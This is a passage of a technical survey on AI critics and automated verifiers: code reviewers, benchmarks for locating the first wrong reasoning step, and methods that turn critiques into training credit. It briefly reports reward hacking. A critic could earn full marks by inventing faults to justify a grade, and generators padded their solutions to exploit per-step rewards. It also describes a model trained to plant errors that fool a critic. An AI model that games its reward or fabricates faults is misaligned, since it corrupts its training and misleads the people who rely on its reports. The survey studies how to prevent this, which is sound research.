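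McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating, compared with 6% when a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques. Because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, the difference reflects both its ability to pick suspicious answers and its ability to explain what is wrong with them. About three-quarters of the critic's reports did not lead the second person to lower the rating substantially.

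Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition programming problems. The contractors saw pairs of programs and had 20 minutes to identify the one that passed the tests, without running either. The researchers suspect the critiques did not help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one passing solution, while the critic had only one try at each program.

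They assumed, but did not test, that better critiques lead to a better generator. They also warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the training data.

### Precision, recall and the cost of a false alarm

Precision is the share of a critic's reports that are right. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and two critics review all 100.

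| Critic | Bugs caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 83% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Thorough | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% | 90% | 0.49 |

F1 is a common way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number. It equals 2PR/(P + R), and it is low if either P or R is low.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If half of the programs had bugs, the thorough critic would catch 45 of 50 and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. If only 2 in 100 had bugs, its precision would be about 8%, though the critic is equally skilled in all three cases. Tests in which every program contains a bug are therefore a poor guide to how often a critic's reports would be wrong in ordinary use. As a generator improves and makes fewer errors, its critic has to improve too, or a growing share of the critic's reports will be wrong.

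Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why OpenAI gave up some recall when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. In their experience, developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a tool that nobody reads catches nothing. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

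Suppose, for example, that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If a bug would take up two hours later, a comment about it is worth making when it has at least a 19% chance of being right. If the bug would take up only 20 minutes, the chance has to be at least 71%. On these assumptions, the thorough critic in the table would be worth reading for serious bugs but not for minor ones.

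OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses a critic to train a code generator. It prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, since no person has to read them. Training can still favour right answers when false alarms are random. If a critic accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at random, right answers earn 0.7 more reward on average. But a critic that always rejects a valid but unusual method will train the generator to avoid it. False alarms also do more harm when the critic assigns credit to single steps, because each one penalises a sound step.

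### Code reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Demand for automatic review has grown with the amount of code AI writes. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

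Trębacz and colleagues describe CriticGPT as a research method that was unsuitable for deployment. It was given one short piece of code at a time. OpenAI's newer reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, can read the whole codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, a GPT-5 model given only the changed lines found many important problems but also reported many that didn't exist. Letting it read the codebase and run programs helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

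By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said it reviewed every pull request inside the company too. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to them were positive.

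The 52.7% is only a rough measure of precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something unimportant or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. The figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody has a list of the bugs that both the reviewer and the author missed. OpenAI measured recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer caught a large share of them while using far fewer tokens than writing the code took. That supports the idea that finding an error is easier than avoiding it, though only for errors that an automatic reviewer had already found.

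Reducing the reviewer's token budget hurt recall more on model-written code than on human-written code. Developers also acted on 46% of its comments when Codex had written the whole change, compared with 53% when people had. The same underlying model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Different mixes of tasks could also explain both differences, and Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

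*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an Anthropic reviewer that filters its own findings. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check each suspected bug to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The reviewer reported at least one finding on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. The averages were 7.5 and 0.5 findings per change. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is much better than OpenAI's figure, but it measures something else, because a dubious comment that an engineer ignores without marking doesn't count against the reviewer. The extra checking adds to the time and cost of a review, which InfoQ (2026) reports as about 20 minutes and $15 to $25. Some developers doubted that this was practical for teams with many changes to review.

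Outside researchers have obtained much worse results. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples. On real pull requests, it reports an F1 of 0.066, which would correspond to precision and recall of about 7% each if the two were equal. Scores on artificial examples greatly overstated performance on real ones. Combining several models did not help, and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 did better than its larger Sonnet 4.6. The models almost never detected database queries that would make a program slow.

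*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested code review over several rounds, in which developers discuss and revise a change. Existing review tools had low F1 scores and consistently low recall. Some models, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2, flagged so few problems that they missed most defects, while GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 better balanced catching defects against raising false alarms. Such scores can understate a critic's ability if the benchmark's list of defects is incomplete, because a real bug missing from the list counts as a false alarm. Even so, the low recall suggests that reviewers tuned to avoid annoying people leave many bugs in the code.

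Short programs with a clear specification are much easier to review, but evaluations of critics on them can still be misleading. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct programs, and more often when the prompt asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an experiment of this kind by Jin and Chen and found that the labels for one benchmark were faulty because the code meant to verify the programs never ran the tests.

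With hand-corrected labels, the models in Farrag's study wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. In a batch of 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, that means roughly five false rejections instead of three, but the longer reviews would also supply about nine fixes that pass the tests. This seems a good trade-off for most uses. However, some of the proposed edits to correct programs introduced failures, so a false alarm can do damage if nobody checks the fix.

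### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

A critique has an effect only if its recipient can use it. CriticGPT's critiques went to a person. In training, the recipient is often another model, which reads the answer and the critique and decides on the reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic makes such a judge more accurate. They prompted existing models and did no training.

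A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model acted as critic, stating whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge was also given only the first model's argument, without a critic. The judge's score was macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and wrong answers.

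| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
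| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The last two columns give the share of reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of just summarising what it had read.

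Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider this more valuable for training than reducing false rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

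All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so the first premise of the case for critics held, but the critic helped in only three cases. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had nothing to add. The judge also largely stopped checking in those two cases once it had a critique to read. Either difference could explain the failures, and five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations from each other or from the models' general ability. The critic's lack of advantage over the judge would also explain CriticGPT's failure on competition problems, where the critic could not find the bugs either.

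Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's essay *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a success and a failure in detail. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave an input that broke the program, so the judge only had to verify one small claim instead of solving the whole problem. It worked out the minimum itself, traced the input and changed its verdict.

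In the failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

In the successful pairs, nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. The judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not the two sides could rebut each other. Rebuttals may help more when the models train on the outcome. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback to train a generator on the verdicts of a deliberately weakened judge. Letting the generator reply to its critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

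## Can critics locate the first wrong step?

For credit assignment, a critic has to find where the reasoning went wrong, whereas a code reviewer is useful if it reports a bug anywhere in a program. Researchers usually test this on mathematics. The critic reads a problem and a solution in numbered steps, then names the first wrong step or states that there is none. The tests stop at the first error because later steps build on it, so whether they are correct is debatable.

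### How the tests get their labels and scores

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three experts judged each one, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, so the test may leave out some of the errors that are hardest to place. Even on the olympiad-level solutions they kept, the first three experts often disagreed about where the error was.

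The score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic correctly identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts as correct. This F1 differs from the one for code reviewers, which combines precision and recall. A critic that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 100%, so it scores 0. A critic with a = 50% and b = 90% scores 64.

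A critic that only guesses a typical position for the first error will usually miss it. *ProcessBench* shows that errors cluster in the early steps, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that position alone can locate the first error in at most 19% of the flawed grade-school solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, found it in 52% of them. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, the gap was much smaller, with 33% for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 23% for position alone.

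*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The 200 solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification, even if its claim was true. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong. The labels can be used to test critics on marking every step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first error. All three tasks use the same kind of F1, which the paper calls balanced F1.

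### What the best critics score

When *ProcessBench* appeared in December 2024, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini led with 87.9. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 61.9. The best process reward model in the comparison scored 56.5, and process reward models trained on values estimated by sampling did much worse.

Most scores were much lower on *Hard2Verify*. Qwen's largest process reward model scored 78.3 on the older test and 37.3 on this one. The table gives results for some of the general models, which were prompted to act as critics without special training.

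| Critic | Judging the whole solution | Marking every step | Naming the first error, asked directly | First error taken from the step marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Judging a whole solution is easier than finding its first error, partly because a critic can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still give the right verdict. Marking every step is also easier than naming the first error. A critic that notices a mistake one step late gets only one mark wrong if it is marking every step, but its whole answer is wrong if it has to name the first error.

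The last two columns differ only in the instructions given to the critic. Strong critics mostly did better when they had to judge each step in turn, but some weaker critics did worse. Pandit and colleagues suspect that judging each step makes the strong critics read more closely.

GPT-5's results also imply that it named the exact step in at least two-thirds of the flawed solutions. Its two accuracies, using its step marks, averaged 76.7%, and an F1 of 75.7 then means that one was about 86% and the other about 68%. These figures don't show which accuracy was for flawed solutions, so two-thirds is the conservative reading. Correction began to help at about the two-thirds level in the simulations by Tyen and colleagues, although those used much easier puzzles and a much weaker generator.

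*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, Amazon, 2026) reports scores for marking every step. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With the paper's own instructions to list defects and the severity of each, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. GPT-5.4's precision and recall were both around 80%, so it missed about one bad step in five, and about one in five of its reports was wrong. The earlier 50-step calculation assumed at most one miss in ten and no false alarms.

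Opus 4.6 had a precision of 81.7% but a recall of only 62.5%. The strict labels may explain part of the low recall, because a critic that reports the original mistake loses recall if it leaves out the steps built on it, even though the original mistake matters most for credit assignment. The solutions came from 2025 models, so these scores don't show how well the 2026 critics would judge solutions from 2026 models.

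A group of critics can do better than one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120B, an open model, list defects independently. Then either the copies debated their findings or another model call merged the lists. The group beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of running Opus.

In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single judgment, but letting the same model reason for longer raised its score for marking steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Voting may help less than debate or merged lists because it discards an error that only one critic noticed, while the other two methods can still use that critic's evidence.

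### Where critics fail

Weak critics mostly fail by approving wrong steps. As the critics in *Hard2Verify* get weaker, the share of wrong steps they catch falls towards zero and the share of correct steps they pass rises towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but only 2.5 at naming the first error in these harder solutions. Critics that are better at solving hard problems generally rank higher, which suggests that a critic needs some of that ability to find errors in their solutions.

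Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were nearly always more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them, and see this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison sets a low bar. A critic that passes every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps the generator got right, so it matches the generator's accuracy without catching a single error. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones.

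Critics also accept claims that a solution hasn't proved. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic from ByteDance, accepted both steps. Finding such a gap is harder than checking a calculation because the critic has to identify what is missing.

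Solutions that reach the right answer can still contain errors, and in *ProcessBench* they did so more often on harder problems. Experts found an error in 3.5% of the correctly answered grade-school solutions, 18.8% of those on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those on the two olympiad sets. A critic that relies on the final answer will miss these errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason process reward models trained on sampled continuations did badly, because a flawed step can still lead to the right answer and get a good label.

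Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked at what Qwen3-8B wrote when it judged wrongly as a critic. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic repeated the line without recalculating it and marked the step correct. In other cases it marked a stylistic choice as an error. The written analysis seemed to justify a verdict the critic had already reached.

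To test this, they compared critiques that caught the error with critiques of the same flawed solutions that missed it. For each critique, they took the critic's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally) at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. Adding the average difference between the two groups to the hidden state at such breaks made the critic stricter, and it then often explained the mistake in detail. The critic's leaning towards a verdict therefore partly forms before it writes its reasons.

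However, applying this adjustment everywhere reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, because a stricter critic catches more errors but also fails more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues reduced both kinds of mistake by first estimating from the hidden state whether the solution was likely to be correct, then making the critic more lenient if it was and stricter if it wasn't. With Qwen3-1.7B on *ProcessBench*, this method scored 3.7 points higher than voting over several critiques and used a quarter of the computation.

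### DeepCritic: training on critiques of critiques

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a critic should write out its analysis. It trained Llama-3-70B to analyse each step of a solution in words before labelling it. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this critic judged 72.2% of solutions correctly. A version trained to label steps without analysis scored 63.8%, hardly better than one trained to give a single verdict on the whole solution (63.0%). The label-only version's objections were more often right, but it caught only 35.9% of wrong solutions, compared with 73.7% for the full critic. These figures measure how well the critics tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they find the faulty step.

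As Qwen3-8B's critiques suggest, writing more doesn't help if the critic merely retraces the solution. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, saw the same habit in other models and designed their training data to break it. They began with solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's public collection of human-labelled steps, and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model do three things for each step:

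1. Write a first critique and a verdict.
2. Check the step again by a different method, or look for flaws in the first critique.
3. Merge the two into one long critique.

Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second-round verdicts on its steps agreed with the human labels. This left about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. In these, the first critique had misjudged 565 of 4,100 faulty steps and 738 of 23,706 sound ones, so the data contains many examples of a critic correcting itself. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these critiques.

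The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic received a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the first wrong step, or for correctly stating that there was no error, and 0 otherwise. One version was trained on 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, and the other on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions. To make the automatic labels, the researchers cut each failed solution after every step and had a model finish it several times. They labelled a step as the first error if every continuation from that step or any later one failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded failed solutions in which no step met both conditions.

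| Critic (7 billion parameters) | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 34.1 |
| After imitating the 4,500 critiques | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no critique training | 63.4 |

Four of the six sets are the parts of *ProcessBench*, where DeepCritic's best version averages about 66, far below o1-mini's 87.9. The reasoning model in the last row is the same size as DeepCritic and scores the same as the version trained on automatic labels, so some of DeepCritic's gain may come from learning to reason at length rather than from anything specific to criticism.

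The critic trained on human labels was better, but it had nearly three times as many labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that labels for single steps remain particularly important for locating errors. In that paper, a process reward model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped a generator revise its work. On MATH500, criticism from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of a generator of the same size from 74.0% to 72.2%, while DeepCritic's raised it to 77.2%. DeepSeek's distilled model produced a larger gain, but it often wrote out the correct answer instead of stopping at the first error as instructed, so its result depends heavily on its ability to solve the problem.

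### Self-Play Critic: training against planted errors

Human labels are expensive and go out of date as generators change. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model plant errors for another to find. Both began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The first, the "sneaky generator", takes a correct step from a solution, picks one of five types of error, and rewrites the step to contain that error. The critic receives the problem, the steps so far and the altered step, and judges whether that step is correct.

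To check that a planted error makes the solution fail, a third model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step is used only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. If the critic then misses the error, the sneaky generator gets a reward of +1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic catches it, the rewards are reversed. The critic also judges unaltered steps, so it can't get a high reward by rejecting every step.

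The method needs no new human labels during the game, but both models were first trained using human labels from PRM800K. The sneaky generator was trained on pairs of right and wrong steps from that dataset, and the critic on about 21,800 critiques that agreed with the dataset's labels.

Self-Play Critic was tested on single steps from *ProcessBench* solutions, with half of the steps wrong. Its average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of training and 77.7% after two. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on the same steps. These figures are not comparable with first-error scores, because the critic judges one step at a time without seeing what follows, and random guessing would score 50%. On DeltaBench, which contains much longer reasoning, Self-Play Critic improved from 54.9% to only 60.5%.

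The game works only when the players are well matched. After the first round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those games lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. The researchers then matched the new sneaky generator against the older critic instead, and it fooled that critic 32.5% of the time. Adding data from these games brought the critic's accuracy to its final 77.7%.

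Chen, Zhang and colleagues then used the critic to check other models' steps as they solved problems. When the critic rejected a step, the model wrote a new one, up to five times. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 87.7% to 92.3% for the distilled DeepSeek model. On the harder AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

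Planted errors, like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT, may differ from the ones that generators make on their own. The damage test also excludes every error from which the third model sometimes recovered, so the critic's training data contains few small errors.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether the faults are real

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict doesn't ensure that its reasons are right. DeepSeek had this problem when it began working on proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. Proofs got a 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed.

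They trained a critic to list a proof's faults and then grade it. At first its reward depended on how close its grade came to the expert's. A critic could therefore earn full marks by giving a bad proof a 0 and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the researchers had experts score the critiques themselves and trained a second model to do the same. The second model checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The critic's reward became

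reward = (1 − |critic's grade − expert's grade|) × quality of the critique

with no reward at all if the output is in the wrong format. If the expert's grade is 0, for example, a critic that also gives 0 but supports it with a critique of quality 0.5 now earns 0.5 instead of 1.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. The reasons given in the earlier critiques had therefore been weaker than the accuracy of the grades suggested. However, the second model both provided the training reward and scored the critiques for this measurement, so some of the improvement may reflect critiques tailored to that model's scoring.

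The second check also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports faults, the second model checks it several times, and the analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade given, the proof receives that grade. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. It assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is narrower and more plausible than the general claim that checking is easier than solving.

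The critic also supplied the reward for training a proof generator, which learned to assess its own proofs by the same standard. With a lot of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the results. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. These results are strong evidence that a learned critic can guide work on proofs, but they don't measure how well the critic locates errors, because it grades whole proofs and describes their faults in prose without having to name the first wrong step.

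### From the first error to credit

A critic that always found the first error would still leave much of credit assignment unsolved. In the counting problem, it would correctly identify the double count as an error but would not distinguish the insight from the idle remark. Critics may learn to ignore this difference. PRM800K has a separate label for steps that are not wrong but make no progress, and Yang and colleagues counted those steps as correct.

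The first error may not be the one that mattered most. Suppose a generator makes a slip that it usually notices, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. Ten steps later it misreads the question, and the chance falls to 0.05. A perfect first-error critic would flag the slip, even though the misreading caused 0.50 of the 0.55 drop. A first-error label also doesn't distinguish a fatal error from one that the generator later repaired.

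The damage test in Self-Play Critic and the automatic labels in DeepCritic come closer to measuring credit, because both test whether a step destroyed the chance of success. But they keep only the clearest cases, so an error that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.3 would not qualify, though it should receive substantial blame.

Even so, locating an error is useful when a generator can resume from that point, and a written explanation helps further. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions to 2026 AIME problems after their group of critics had reported a defect in each. The model solved 71.2% when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also given a description of each defect and its severity.

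Agent benchmarks have begun to test whether critics can identify which error mattered. Agent Error Bench, which *GPRM* (2026) uses, requires critics to find the earliest critical error in tasks such as online shopping and, in one version, the part of the agent responsible. Finding errors in agents' work is still difficult. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate phones, in which one model flags possible errors from screenshots and a second checks each one against what happened on the screen. This check raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8%, but recall stayed at about 51%, so the system missed nearly half of the errors.

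## How does a critique become credit for single steps?

A critique is text, but the update rule needs a number, the advantage, for every token. Some methods turn the critic's judgement of a step directly into a reward, so any error in the judgement carries over to the credit. Others use the critique to produce an output that can be checked, such as a revised solution, and reward that. A third approach uses the critic only to pick a promising step, then measures how much the step changed the generator's chance of success.

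### Turning judgements into rewards

The most direct method is to have a critic list the wrong steps and deduct reward from their tokens. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, tried this on mathematics. Their critics were general language models with 70 or 72 billion parameters and no special training as critics. The critic received the problem, a reference solution and an attempt in numbered steps, and it returned the numbers of the wrong steps. Because a single critique is noisy, the researchers collected four per attempt. They counted a step as wrong if all four critiques listed it or, in another version, if at least two did. The reward for each token was

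reward = 2 × (1 if the final answer is right, else 0) − (1 if the token is in a wrong step, else 0)

A token in a successful attempt therefore gets a reward of 2, or 1 if its step is flawed. A token in a failed attempt gets 0, or −1 if its step is flawed. Training then subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards to get the advantage.

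With the weights 2 and 1, every token of a successful attempt scores higher than every token of a failed one. When Xie and colleagues raised the deduction from 1 to 5, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator learned to write long, simple, correct steps while its accuracy fell. Nie and colleagues saw the same kind of padding when they rewarded correct sentences.

The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. In the middle column, the same large critic judged only the solution as a whole, and the researchers combined its verdict with the check of the final answer.

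| Generator | GRPO | GRPO with whole-solution verdicts | CAPO, best voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 13.4 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 21.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.8 |

The gains seem to depend on the critic's marks on single steps, not just on access to a large critic, because whole-solution verdicts from the same critic added almost nothing. But the GRPO baseline was weak. It left both Qwen models no better than they were before reinforcement learning (the larger one started at 31.3), so a better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed the gap.

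Giving the critic the reference solution made little difference. In a separate test, the 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 33.1 when the critic had the reference and 32.4 when it didn't. That critic was ten times the generator's size, and a smaller critic might need the reference more.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, used a similar method to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their critic is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change during training. It receives the question, the correct answer and the finished attempt, including everything that later searches returned, and labels each search good or bad. Unlike a baseline, a reward may depend on later tokens, and hindsight makes it easier to see which search found the useful page. The labels enter the update as follows:

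credit for a turn = (1 if good, else 0) ÷ number of good turns in the attempt

A = 0.25 × credit for the turn + 0.75 × GRPO advantage

Suppose a failed attempt has a GRPO advantage of −0.65 and contains two good search turns and one bad one. Each good turn gets 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.65, or about −0.36, and the bad one gets −0.49. The method therefore reduces the penalty for good turns in a failed attempt without rewarding them. Good turns share a fixed total, so each one gets less when there are more of them.

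The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each paired with a critic of the same size. On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, the critic raised the average share of exactly right answers from 31.0% to 34.3% for the smaller generator and from 35.3% to 38.4% for the larger.

Some of this gain came from showing the critic the correct answer. When the larger generator's critic didn't receive it, the average was 36.6%, a gain of 1.3 points instead of 3.1. But most of the difference between the two critics came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Longer training may also have contributed to the gain. Runs that used only the final reward collapsed after about 400 steps, while runs with the critic stayed stable, and the researchers reported the last checkpoint before any collapse.

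To check the labels, Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared them with human judgements of the turns in 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter critic agreed with them about as often as estimates from sampled continuations did. This comparison treats the human labels as correct, but people, like the critics, judge whether a search looks useful, not how much it changed the agent's chance of success. Of the methods compared, only sampled continuations estimated that effect. *CAPO* and *CriticSearch* both rely on the critic's judgement instead.

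### Training on a revised attempt

A critique can also lead to a better attempt, which then becomes training material. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, used this for problems on which every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the case in which GRPO learns nothing. A critic comments on each failed attempt and the generator revises it. Training adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first, and computes

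A = R − average reward of the original attempts and the added revisions

If seven attempts fail and one added revision succeeds, the average reward is 1/8. Every token of the revision gets a credit of +0.875, and every token of the failures gets −0.125. The update treats the revision as an answer to the problem alone, without the failed attempt or the critique, so the generator learns to write the better solution unaided. It gives extra weight to tokens in the revision to which the generator currently assigns low probability.

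In this method, credit for single steps comes only from differences between attempts. Suppose all seven failed attempts at the counting problem contain the insight and the double count, and the revision keeps the insight but counts 60 numbers instead of 70. The double count gets only negative pushes and the corrected count only a positive one. The insight gets both, but the positive push is stronger because training averages the failures and the revisions separately. But if the revision also keeps the idle remark, the remark gets as much credit as the insight.

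Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether critiques could help a model solve problems it still failed after ordinary training. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B failed all four tries on 29% of its training problems. When told only that its solution was wrong, it corrected the solution for 7.1% of these problems. Also giving it the right final answer didn't help (6.9%), but with a step-by-step critique it corrected 55.4%.

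They then trained the model on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| Improved GRPO, still without critiques | 42.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, generator told only that it was wrong | 44.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, generator also given the final answer | 45.3 |
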